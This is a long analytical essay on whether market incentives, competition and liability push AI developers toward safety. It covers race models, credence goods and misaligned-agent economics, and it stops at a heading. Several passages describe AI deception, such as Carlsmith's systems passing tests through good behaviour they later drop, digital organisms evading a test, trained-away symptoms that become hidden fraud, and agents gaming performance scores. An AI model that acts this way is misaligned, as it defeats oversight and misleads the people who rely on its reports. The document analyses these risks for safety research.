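Leaded petrol caused both concentrated and diffuse harm, and society responded to the two at very different speeds. American companies began selling petrol with a lead additive in 1923 because it made engines run more smoothly. In 1924 several workers at plants that made the additive died of lead poisoning. Newspapers reported the deaths, and the manufacturer suspended sales in 1925. It resumed them the next year, after an official committee found no good grounds for a ban as long as the additive was handled under proper rules.

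The lead in exhaust fumes reached far more people. It lowered children's intelligence, mostly by amounts no parent could have noticed. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s but didn't ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. A driver who avoided leaded petrol would have done almost nothing for his own children, because nearly all the lead they breathed came from other people's cars.

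Climate change works much the same way on a larger scale. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about 190 dollars of harm worldwide. A typical American petrol car emits between 4 and 5 tonnes a year, which does 800 or 900 dollars of harm. If that harm fell equally on everyone alive, the driver's own share would be about a hundred-thousandth of a cent. Self-interest alone therefore gives people almost no reason to drive less, though concern about the climate has led many to do so.

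The comparison between climate change and AI fails in several ways. Over a billion people drive cars, but only a few companies develop the most capable AI models. Each company may account for a noticeable part of the total risk, and a government or an agreement would have to restrain far fewer decision-makers. That makes the AI problem easier to solve.

AI is also harder to regulate than pollution because its risk has no standard unit. Two systems of the same size and price can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, and doctors can measure lead in a child's blood. Regulators could also take the lead out of petrol and leave drivers with a product that worked. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* accepts the comparison between catastrophic AI risk and environmental risk only "in some narrow ways", because both can involve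 irreversible harm.

Carlsmith adds that people who deploy AI have more reason for caution than people who decide to emit carbon. The harm to those emitters is usually small and distant, but a severe AI disaster could harm the people who deployed the system, perhaps immediately.

### Why developers' own safety is not enough

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developers and their families too. Critics of the externality argument conclude that well-informed developers already have enough reason to be careful. On this view, any disasters that still happened would come from ignorance, and research into what AI systems will do would prevent them better than a tax.

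The objection is right that a threat to their own lives gives developers far more to lose than lawsuits or lost sales do, but their lives are still a tiny part of the total harm. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, each in a household of four. If a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people on Earth, those households would account for 20,000 of the deaths. At 10 million dollars a life, their loss would be equivalent to 200 billion dollars, but that would be only 0.00025% of the total harm.

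The table shows the highest risk of such a catastrophe that a decision-maker would accept to gain $10 million, depending on whose lives they count.

| Lives counted | Value of a life | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Own household of four | $10 million | 1 in 4 |
| Own household of four | $1 billion | 1 in 400 |
| Households of all 5,000 employees | $10 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Everyone alive | $10 million | 1 in 8 billion |

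The official value of a life is probably too low for wealthy executives, who would pay far more than most people to avoid a risk of death. But even an executive who valued each life in his household at a billion dollars would accept a risk of 1 in 400 for this gain. If he valued everyone's life at the official figure, he would accept a risk of only 1 in 8 billion. So self-interest would rule out the most reckless releases but allow many that would be terrible for society.

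Concern for their own survival can also encourage people to take risks. Jones cites his earlier result that fairly large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. An ageing executive may want to develop AI faster in the hope that it will cure the diseases likely to kill him. Others may value something else above their safety. Carlsmith notes that people have knowingly risked death for power, glory, military victory and scientific discovery.

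Grace later led a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which the Australian Treasury lecture describes. They estimated how likely AI was to lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on which of three wordings the question used. All of them had published AI research, so many had evidently kept working in a field they thought might kill them. Most probably believed their own work added little to the danger, and some may have hoped to reduce it. The estimates may also be guesses they held loosely. Still, the answers fit Grace's argument better than the idea that fear for one's own life keeps people away from dangerous technology.

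A company that believes others will deploy anyway may not be deterred even by the prospect of its own ruin. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two developers in a race that only one can win. If the winner's system is misaligned, it ruins both of them. A developer that lets its rival go first faces the same risk of ruin and also loses the prize. The risk of ruin therefore doesn't affect the decision to deploy, however bad ruin would be.

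This result assumes that the race is already under way and that one of the two will deploy. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can still choose not to race. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Developers who could monitor one another and stop together might therefore protect everyone else while acting only in their own interest.

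Self-interest could also be enough to hold back a single developer, if the people in charge believed that a release was quite likely to kill them soon and that nobody else would go ahead in their place. Carlsmith gives the example of a virus that could kill everyone, whose makers would all have a strong incentive to keep it from escaping. But nobody earns money from letting such a virus escape, while an AI system can be very profitable for years before it does any harm.

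Even these conditions would not help when the harm to each person is small. An executive whose product makes a billion people slightly worse at judging what is true may be one of them, but he keeps the profits and loses no more than anyone else.

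## The case that a system can satisfy its buyers and still be misaligned

Buyers reject AI systems that visibly fail them, as the house-cleaning robots example suggested, but they put much less pressure on developers to fix faults they never notice. On this view, the market demands alignment only in the behavior buyers can see.

A system can satisfy its buyers and still be misaligned in two ways. It may do exactly what its operator wants while harming other people. Or it may fail its operator too, but only after passing every test and doing well in early use. Better information would help more in the second case. A company that learns its accounting system will eventually lose it money has a reason to fix the system, but a company that learns its system harms strangers may keep using it.

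### Serving the operator at other people's expense

*Aligned with Whom?* illustrates the difference between operator alignment and social alignment with the example of a developer called Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise user engagement on a social network. The model succeeds, but it also increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, the model has failed him, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the model has operator alignment but not social alignment.

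The model and the polarisation are the same in both versions, but Mark has a reason to change the model only if the polarisation dismays him or the revenue falls. Another character in the paper, Ted, wants to screen job applicants without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. His system infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are still biased. Ted would probably pay to have this fixed once he knew. An employer who didn't mind the bias could be quite happy with the same system.

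Social alignment is harder to define, because people disagree about what is good for society. *Aligned with Whom?* applies the term only where there is general agreement, for example that saving lives is good. Under its definition, a system can harm some people and still be socially aligned. A company whose better AI wins customers from a rival hurts the rival, but most societies accept that harm because competition benefits consumers.

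### How an incomplete proxy lowers total value

Few developers set out to harm outsiders, but they optimise what they can measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that this can do great damage when the measure leaves out things people value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates misspecified goals in AI to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can observe only imperfectly. Employers face this problem when, for example, paying call-centre staff by the call leads them to keep calls short.

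In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person relies on a machine to improve several attributes of the world. The person can't list every attribute they care about, so the machine works step by step to raise a proxy that depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond a certain point more of one means less of another.

Their example is a content recommendation service whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each of the four gets a score, and total value is the sum of the scores. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use ad revenue and engagement quality as the proxy for total value.

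Suppose the service starts with a score of 1 on both parts of the proxy and 7 on both omitted attributes. The table shows what happens as the machine shifts resources towards the proxy.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total value first rises from 16 to 20, so anyone who judged the system on its early months would have seen a real improvement. After that, each increase in the proxy lowers total value. By the third row, the proxy is seven times its starting value, but total value is back to 16. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.1 and lowers total value by 1.9.

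The designers in this example care about all four attributes, so the machine eventually fails its own operator. But the same arithmetic applies if the company wants only revenue and engagement, and the public bears the loss of diversity and well-being. Where the company stops then depends on how much of that loss it bears. A company that bears all of it stops at the second row. One that bears half stops when revenue and engagement each score about 6.3 and diversity and well-being each score about 3.2, for a total value of 19.0. One that bears a tenth stops at about 7.0 and 0.7, for a total of 15.5, which is slightly lower than at the start.

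In general, if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could reduce one further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. In the table, the damage stops at 14.1 because well-being can't fall below zero. But if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, total value eventually drops below any given level, whatever method the machine uses and whichever attributes the proxy includes.

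This holds if pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, for any amount of value, the feasible states worth at least that much must form a compact set. Diminishing returns can make this true, because each further unit of revenue is worth less or displaces more of something else.

The theorem describes what happens eventually, but it doesn't predict when harm will occur or how large it is likely to be. A company may stop optimising long before the harm exceeds the benefit, because further gains no longer cover the cost of the engineers. The model also assumes that the proxy and the omitted attributes trade off against each other. When they rise together, as commercial success and safety seem to have done for self-driving cars, a company can protect people its proxy leaves out.

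Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is a machine that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. It can raise total value without this danger, but it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is to keep revising the proxy. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement are the right things to pursue, because a small part of the shared limit yields seven times as much revenue as well-being. At 5 and 5 this advantage is gone, and the designers should stop the machine or choose a new proxy.

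Revision works in the model if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A company would also need a way to notice that well-being had fallen and a reason to care, and it has less reason to look when its share of the harm is smaller.

### Why good test results are weak evidence

A hidden fault may also hurt the company that runs the system. Carlsmith worries mainly about systems that attract buyers but are still unsafe, and he expects even incautious companies to test extensively before they deploy. But a useful system that does well in tests is tempting to deploy, especially for a company with competitors, and no set of tests can cover every situation the system will face after release. Tests miss more if the world is changing quickly, if the developers don't understand how the system works, or if it can gain new knowledge and abilities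 in use.

He illustrates this with an imagined species of chimpanzee that scientists have engineered to be far more intelligent than people. The scientists confine the chimps to a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. Given the right rewards, the chimps can design vaccines, clean energy prototypes and business strategies. They don't care about helping people, and they would seize power if it brought them more food and entertainment, but they have no opportunity to do so in the laboratory.

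Carlsmith thinks that if a pandemic broke out and everyone knew the chimps could quickly design a vaccine, the pressure to use them would be strong. Other people would want their help to win a senate race or make a billion dollars, and anyone who refused it would fall behind. As the chimps were used more widely, some would come across chances to gain power that never arose in the laboratory. Their good behaviour there could have been genuine but dependent on conditions that no longer held. Carlsmith adds that some people would use the chimps even if they strongly suspected that the good behaviour would not last.

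The analogy assumes that the chimps have the wrong motives, so it can't show that AI systems will have them too. But it does explain why a successful trial can increase the danger. A purchasing system that only recommends suppliers may work perfectly for a year. Because of that record, the company then lets it sign contracts and make payments, which it has never done before.

A capable system might also behave well to pass its tests. If deployment would help it achieve its long-term aims, it would have a reason to act as its testers wanted, whatever those aims were. Carlsmith expects developers to catch crude versions of this deception in simpler systems, but he doubts that the experience would prepare them for a system much cleverer than they are.

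Even very simple programs can get past a test without planning to. Carlsmith quotes an account of an experiment in which a researcher named Ofria tried to stop digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves and mutate) from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent had. The organisms evolved to pause their copying in the test environment and resume it outside. When Ofria randomised the inputs to the test, they evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test.

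A good result is weaker evidence that a system is sound if faulty systems often get the same result. Suppose 10% of candidate systems have a serious hidden fault, and sound systems always pass. If faulty systems pass one time in ten, a pass reduces the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1%, but if they pass 95% of the time, it reduces the chance only to 9.5%. Carlsmith also suspects that systems that merely seem safe enough to use will be much easier to build than systems that are safe. If so, the proportion of faulty candidates could be far higher than 10%.

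### What buyers pay when they can't recognise safety

Economists call a product a credence good if its buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023) traces the study of such goods to a 1973 paper by Darby and Karni. Car repair is a common example. A driver whose car starts again knows the repair worked, but not whether the car needed the expensive new part. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes three ways a seller who knows more than the customer can cheat: doing too little, doing too much, or doing the cheap job and charging for the expensive one.

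An AI developer does too little if it hides a symptom when its system needs a deeper repair. Customers who can't tell the difference have almost no chance of catching this, so by the reputation formula, hardly any profit margin is large enough to deter the developer from doing it.

In theory, two things can protect the customer, and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) gives an example of each. If customers can verify which treatment they received, sellers charge 3 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one. They make the same profit on both, so they have no reason to recommend the wrong one. If customers can't verify the treatment but sellers must solve the problem, sellers solve it but always charge for the major treatment. With AI, verification would mean that customers could see what safety work a developer had done. A duty to solve the problem helps less if a hidden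 fault takes years to appear, because until then nobody can tell whether the developer has met that duty.

Developers who invest in safety also lose out when buyers can't recognise it. The economist George Akerlof explained why in a 1970 paper about the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose a safe AI system is worth 100 dollars to a buyer and costs 90 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth 60 and costs 55. Safety adds 40 dollars of value for 35 dollars of cost. But if half the systems on the market are safe and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most 80 dollars for any of them. The safe developer would lose at least 10 dollars on each sale, so it withdraws or stops spending on safety. Buyers then expect only unsafe systems and pay no more than 60 dollars. In this example, the safe developer can cover its costs only if at least 75% of systems are safe.

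These buyers would gladly pay for a safe system if they could recognise one. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates such a market in a user study, giving people different amounts of information about the quality of the AI systems they choose between. Some of the low-quality systems, or "lemons", match the good ones on one dimension of quality but are worse on another, so a buyer who checks only the first would see no difference. In the paper's theory, full disclosure solves the problem because users can then choose by true quality.

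Disclosure does less for AI than it would for used cars. In Akerlof's model, sellers know which cars are bad, but an AI developer may not know whether its own system is safe, and so may be unable to tell buyers. Car buyers also want a good car for themselves. If an AI system's faults hurt only other people, buyers may pay nothing extra for a safer one, even when they can tell which one is safer.

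### Training away the symptom

Edelman argued that companies would act once misalignment reduced their profits. A reader who replied to him agreed, but expected them to do the wrong thing. In the reader's scenario, many AI systems start doing things like shoddy accounting, and everyone says that safety is very important. Then somebody notices that penalising the bad behaviour in training makes it stop. A few people object that the systems have only learned to look aligned, but hardly anyone listens. New rules require every developer to use the method, and the number of failures falls.

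Some failures still happen, but people blame them on a technique that needs more work. Meanwhile, AI systems come to control more of the economy, until they control enough to do catastrophic damage and turn on the people who rely on them. Throughout the story, each business wants the fraud in its own accounts to stop but has little reason to find out why it happened.

The reader compared this to the overuse of antibiotics. A doctor who prescribes them too readily may help the patient, but the bacteria that survive are resistant, and other patients suffer for it later. Penalties in training could likewise remove the misbehaviour that people detect and leave the rest. The comparison is limited because laboratories can measure resistance, whereas developers can't measure a fault that stays hidden in tests.

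Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes a similar scenario in more detail. Early customer-service systems give false information or offend people, so companies train them to behave better. The problems become much rarer, and some observers conclude that the market has taken care of safety. Later systems fake data to make their algorithms look better, or steal money when told to earn it. Companies again train the systems to stop whatever bad behavior they find. As a result, systems that used to steal whenever they could now steal only when people are unlikely ever to find out.

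Two characters then argue about a chart that shows fewer incidents as the systems become more powerful. One thinks a large enough model would have no incidents. The other points out that the chart would look the same if the systems were getting better at hiding what they did. The post compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on drugs but was later found to have been good at hiding his drug use.

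Both stories assume that hiding the problem is easier than solving it. Sometimes training may remove the cause along with the symptom, as when a customer-service system had never learned the right refund policy. The worry applies to faults where the training signal rewards concealment. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that developers penalise for lying, which may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect.

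### Warnings from weaker systems

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, gives a reason to expect people to discover such a fault in time. If AI improves gradually and the problem is real, weaker systems should show some sign of it well before it can cause a catastrophe. He hopes people would then not continue with systems that keep failing in the same way, and they would have time to work on solutions.

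Carlsmith calls these early failures warning shots and agrees they are plausible. Weaker systems are worse at predicting when people will catch them, and people can correct them more easily. A serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Societies have sometimes turned away from a technology despite seemingly strong incentives to pursue it, as with human cloning. He thinks such responses and continued research could well be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

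But Carlsmith doesn't think we can rely on such warnings. If developers only train away the symptom, the warnings stop while the fault remains. Warnings may also become rarer because systems get better at predicting what people will detect. The period when systems misbehave in obvious ways could be very short, since a system that understands the advantages of gaining power may soon understand the risk of getting caught. Some companies may also carry on despite the warnings. He points to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions were still a problem decades later.

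Warnings are sufficient only if AI improves slowly enough for people to learn from them, the failures are visible, and developers look for the cause. People who take the warnings seriously also need some way to restrain those who don't. A gradual harm to outsiders, such as polarisation, may produce no warning.

### Harder tests and outside audits

Buyers are likely to test AI systems more carefully as they give them more important work. A bank that lets a system make payments has more to lose than a person who asks it for a recipe, and the bank can afford experts. This is a good reason to expect fewer common faults in expensive systems.

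Rare faults are much harder to rule out. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the bank can be 95% confident that the system's true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 faultless test payments, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 bad payments among a million. Lowering that limit to 1 in a million would take about 3 million faultless trials. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. Carlsmith questions these assumptions. The bank will also test for its own losses, not for harm to people who never do business with it.

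An outside auditor could spread the cost of testing over many buyers and might get access that no single customer would. In the market for lemons described above, a reliable certificate would let the safe developer charge up to 100 dollars, so it could stay in business as long as the audit cost less than 10 dollars per sale. But suppose half the systems are unsafe, and a third of those pass the audit along with all the safe ones. Only 75% of certified systems are then safe, so buyers will pay at most 90 dollars, which covers the safe developer's other costs but leaves nothing for the audit.

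An audit is something of a credence good too, because a buyer who can't judge the system may not be able to judge the auditor either. If developers choose and pay their auditors, they may prefer lenient ones. An auditor also needs a test that can catch a faulty system even when it behaves well. Cold Takes suggests that one such test might examine what happens inside the system instead of relying only on its behavior.

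Even an accurate audit changes a buyer's decision only if the buyer cares about the findings. If an auditor proved that Mark's model increases polarisation, advertisers might still buy space on his network. The audit would then help only if regulators, courts or the public used it to make the harm expensive for him.

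## Whether competition makes companies spend more or less on safety

Competition can push a company to hurry, which is the effect earlier arguments emphasized. It can also make a company more careful, because customers can switch to a rival after a bad experience. Three formal models of competition in AI reach different conclusions about which effect is stronger, mainly because they have different assumptions about who bears the losses from accidents and about the money, time or capability a developer gives up to make a system safer.

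### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losing teams' precautions.

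A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. In Tan's model, described earlier, the risk of ruin didn't affect the decision because it was the same whoever won. Here each team controls its own risk, so the fear of disaster partly restrains it.

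How much a team gains by reducing its precautions depends on how widely the teams' capabilities vary. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. If μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If μ is larger, reducing precautions helps less.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. They choose the same safety level, so each wins half the time. If one team now lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε / μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with a probability of about s whoever builds it, and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The expected gain is therefore ε × s × e / μ. But the team's AI is also riskier in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, which costs ε / 2. The gain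 and the cost are equal at

s = μ / (2e),

and both teams take full precautions if this comes to more than 1.

With μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. The teams don't cut safety further because winning is worth less when the AI is more likely to cause a disaster. If both had taken full precautions, each would still have won half the time, and its expected payoff would have been 0.5 instead of 0.25.

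The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to show how the risk of disaster changes with the conditions of the race.

| Conditions | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

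Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a larger role for skill. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, with enmity e = 0.5 and the importance of skill μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. In that case, only teams that know they are weak cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

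The three researchers were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut precautions to catch up. If every team's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions when the runner-up is close behind. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by merging teams, building trust between them and favouring research where taking risks saves little time. Keeping capabilities secret could also help, although they warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

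### Whether safety slows a developer down

The race model has no customers, courts or regulators, and it assumes that every precaution puts a developer further behind. Carlsmith gives examples in both directions. A system that pursues only short-term objectives has less reason to deceive people or gather resources, since the benefits of doing so mostly come later. But people will probably want AI to do long-term tasks, such as running factories and managing scientific experiments, so a developer that offered only short-term systems would lose business to one that offered long-term systems too.

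Specialised systems are more promising. An AI that is very good at one kind of scientific research but can't hack computers or manipulate people seems much less dangerous. Its developer might give up nothing by specialising, since the AI could be just as useful for curing cancer. Carlsmith adds that developers can optimise a specialised system more heavily for its task, just as the best dedicated cameras are better than phone cameras.

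The advantage of finishing first is uncertain too. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, the first company to release a technology can tie customers to its product and secure scarce researchers, data and hardware, but a later company can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. The paper cites work arguing that the advantages of following often outweigh those of going first. It presents its own analysis of AI races as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

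AI development may also be a race with no finish line, in which companies compete to stay ahead. They would still have a reason to hurry whenever the gap between them was small. Research cited in the paper finds that one company eventually tends to pull well ahead in such races. The further ahead it is, the less it gains by trading safety for speed.

### Why drug companies compete without a collapse in safety

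Drug companies also want to reach the market before their rivals, yet they don't compete by dropping their safety tests. The most plausible explanation, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, is that established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Regulation, industry standards, liability and customers together set a minimum level of safety, and companies compete without going below it.

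The history of American drug regulation fits this explanation. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent without checking whether the mixture was toxic, and no law required such a check. A year later, Congress made companies show that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. The fear of losing customers was not enough to make the company run a simple test, even though that fear should have been unusually strong, since the victims were its own customers and died within days or weeks.

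Requiring companies to meet a safety standard before they sell a product changes the penalty for failure and also keeps them from getting ahead by skipping safety work. A drug company that skips its trials does not get to market sooner, because it can't sell the drug without them. If a regulator could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9 in the two-team race, the risk of disaster could not exceed 10%, and both teams would slow down equally, so neither would fall behind the other.

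The comparison with drug companies doesn't show that AI companies will behave the same way without similar rules. The paper argues that the same incentives exist for AI but appear to be weaker, partly because neither buyers nor developers can easily tell how safe a complex model is. If one country regulates AI companies, they may also move elsewhere. If one company suddenly gained the equivalent of many years of progress, customers and courts might respond too late to influence what it did.

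The paper also allows for other explanations of the drug industry's record. Trying to build a large lead may be a poor strategy in a technological race, or an unidentified factor may discourage companies from cutting safety. Either could also apply to AI, in which case the race model would be too pessimistic about both industries.

Companies could also agree to maintain their precautions. According to the paper, they are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, if they all gain a lot when everyone cooperates and lose a lot when nobody does, and if a company would lose little by cooperating alone and gain little by cheating.

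The two-team race meets some of these conditions better than others. If both teams promise full precautions and one secretly cheats, the cheater's best choice, with μ and e equal to 1, is a safety level of about 0.82. Its expected payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.54, while the honest team's falls from 0.50 to 0.33. The gain from cheating is fairly small, but a team that trusts a cheating rival loses about a third of its expected payoff. Inspections that reassured each team about the other might therefore be enough to keep both careful.

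Such an agreement would have to be narrow. A price war also hurts the companies involved, but it helps their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end one. Companies can promise to run the same safety tests and still compete on price and research.

### When the buyers pay for accidents

The race model covers developers but not the businesses that buy from them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies those businesses and finds that competition can make them spend more on safety than is best for their industry.

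In Tsoy's example, several travel agencies use the same provider's language model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or a regulator fines it. Neither directly harms the provider, which benefits from safety only because agencies will pay more for access to a safer model.

The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with the provider over its access fee. Once the fees are settled, each agency decides how much further safety training to do on its own data. Finally, the agencies compete for customers, each deciding how much to sell.

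An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / n^β.

Here n is the amount of safety training data used for the agency's version of the model, and a is the cost that would remain if the training were perfect. b measures how much insufficient training adds to the cost, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that added cost. Tsoy bases this formula on research into how AI models' error rates fall as training data grows.

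Suppose a is $2, b is $10 and β is 0.5. With 100 training examples, each sale costs the agency $3, of which $1 comes from insufficient training. The cost falls to $2.10 with 10,000 examples and $2.01 with a million. The first 9,900 extra examples therefore save the agency 90 cents a sale, while the next 990,000 save only 9 cents. The provider's data is also less relevant to travel agencies than the agencies' own data, so it counts for less in the model.

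An agency that reduces its accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more. Some of the extra sales are to people who would otherwise have bought nothing, and others are taken from rival agencies. Both kinds of sale benefit the agency, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when a customer only changes agencies. The agencies together therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit.

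The size of the excess depends on the number of firms and how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's. Tsoy measures how similar the products are on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares two cases, assuming that β is 1 and that firms do at least some training of their own. It also compares training with the level that would be best for firms and consumers together, before counting any harm accidents do to consumers.

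| Firms and similarity of products | Compared with the best level for industry profit | Compared with the best level for firms and consumers together |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, similarity 0.5 | 15% more | 13% less |
| Five firms, similarity 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

Adding competitors does not always increase safety, though, because it also leaves each firm with fewer sales over which to recover the cost of its training. At a similarity of 0.5, going from two firms to five reduces the training behind each firm's model by about 17%, unless the provider makes up the difference.

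The provider may also invest too little because its customers don't act together. Suppose extra safety training would cost it 60 million dollars and save each of ten agencies 10 million, or 100 million in total. If bargaining leaves the provider with half of the savings, it receives 50 million and loses 10 million on the training. If each agency paid it 7 million instead, the provider and the agencies would all be better off. But the agencies don't make this deal because each bargains separately, and only after the provider has decided how much to invest. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem among the firms.

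The provider's incentive to invest in safety grows with the number of firms that buy from it, because the same training benefits all of them. In a large market, the provider may do so much safety work that the firms add none of their own. The firms do less as the provider does more, but the total amount of safety work never falls. This is encouraging for an industry in which a few developers supply thousands of businesses, as long as those businesses can recognise safety and pay for it.

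If a regulator only moves part of the firms' existing liability for accidents to the provider, the provider passes the cost back to them through higher fees, and the amount of safety training stays the same. A minimum safety standard can increase it, but a very strict one could lead firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become predictably less frequent with more training. The model also assumes that additional safety training never makes a system less useful and that companies gain nothing by releasing a product first. These assumptions remove most of the pressure that drives the race model. They are reasonable for a travel agency's chatbot but much less so for a developer deciding whether to release the most powerful system yet built.

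The firms also consider only the accident costs they bear themselves. Suppose an accident costs outsiders three times what it costs the firm. If β is 1, a firm that had to pay for all the harm would do about twice as much safety training as one that pays only its own costs. A firm that spends 9% more than is best for firms and consumers would then still spend far too little for society.

### When AI agents divert computing capacity

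Both models so far treat safety as something a company chooses. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks what happens when companies give computing capacity to AI agents that have their own aims. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

In Pinter's model, agents are misaligned with the owners of the firms that use them. Each agent values its firm's profit but also a proxy score that is worth nothing to the owner. An agent that writes software, for example, might use computing capacity to pass performance tests without delivering software that works. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied how an incomplete proxy reduces total value, and Pinter studies whether market prices can limit that loss.

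Suppose the firm has capacity A and the agent diverts x of it to the proxy task. The agent maximises

R × profit from (A − x) + score from x,

where R is the fraction of its profit that the firm can expect to keep after any economy-wide disaster. Each further unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before. The agent therefore diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to expected profit as to the score. If profit is worth more from the start, the agent diverts nothing, even though its aims are misaligned.

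Prices restrain diversion because firms in this economy need useful AI and human workers together. When agents divert more capacity, less is left for workers to use, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer AI both make the remaining useful capacity more valuable. In Pinter's main example, if agents diverted half of their capacity, another unit of useful AI would be worth 74% more than if they diverted none. Since the agents care somewhat about profit, this gives them a reason to return to useful work.

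The restraint depends on that concern for profit, because an agent that cared only about its score would not respond to prices at all. The restraint can also still allow a good deal of harm. Prices discourage diversion only because it costs the firm money, and they don't reflect the damage to anyone else.

That damage can make the problem worse. Pinter assumes that a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely as agents throughout the economy divert more capacity. For example, an agent might attack other companies' systems, or a failure might spread through software many firms share. Each firm has little effect on this risk, so it ignores its own contribution.

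A disaster reduces profits but not the agents' scores. An agent can get credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the income from the software. A higher risk of disaster therefore makes useful work less attractive, so agents divert more, which raises the risk again. If a disaster reduced scores and profits by the same proportion, this feedback would disappear.

The feedback can make expectations self-fulfilling, so the same economy can have two stable outcomes. If everyone expects little diversion, firms can expect to keep most of their profits, and useful work is attractive. If everyone expects a lot, future profits look doubtful and the agents concentrate on their scores. The table shows both outcomes for an example in which a disaster destroys 99% of output.

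| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Probability of disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion | 99% | 66% |

A third equilibrium lies between them, at about 35%, but a small change in expectations would push the economy away from it. Without the shared risk, agents in this example would divert only about 1.4% of their capacity, and there would be only one equilibrium. Pinter chose the numbers to show that two stable outcomes are possible, not to describe today's economy.

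### Too much or too little investment in AI

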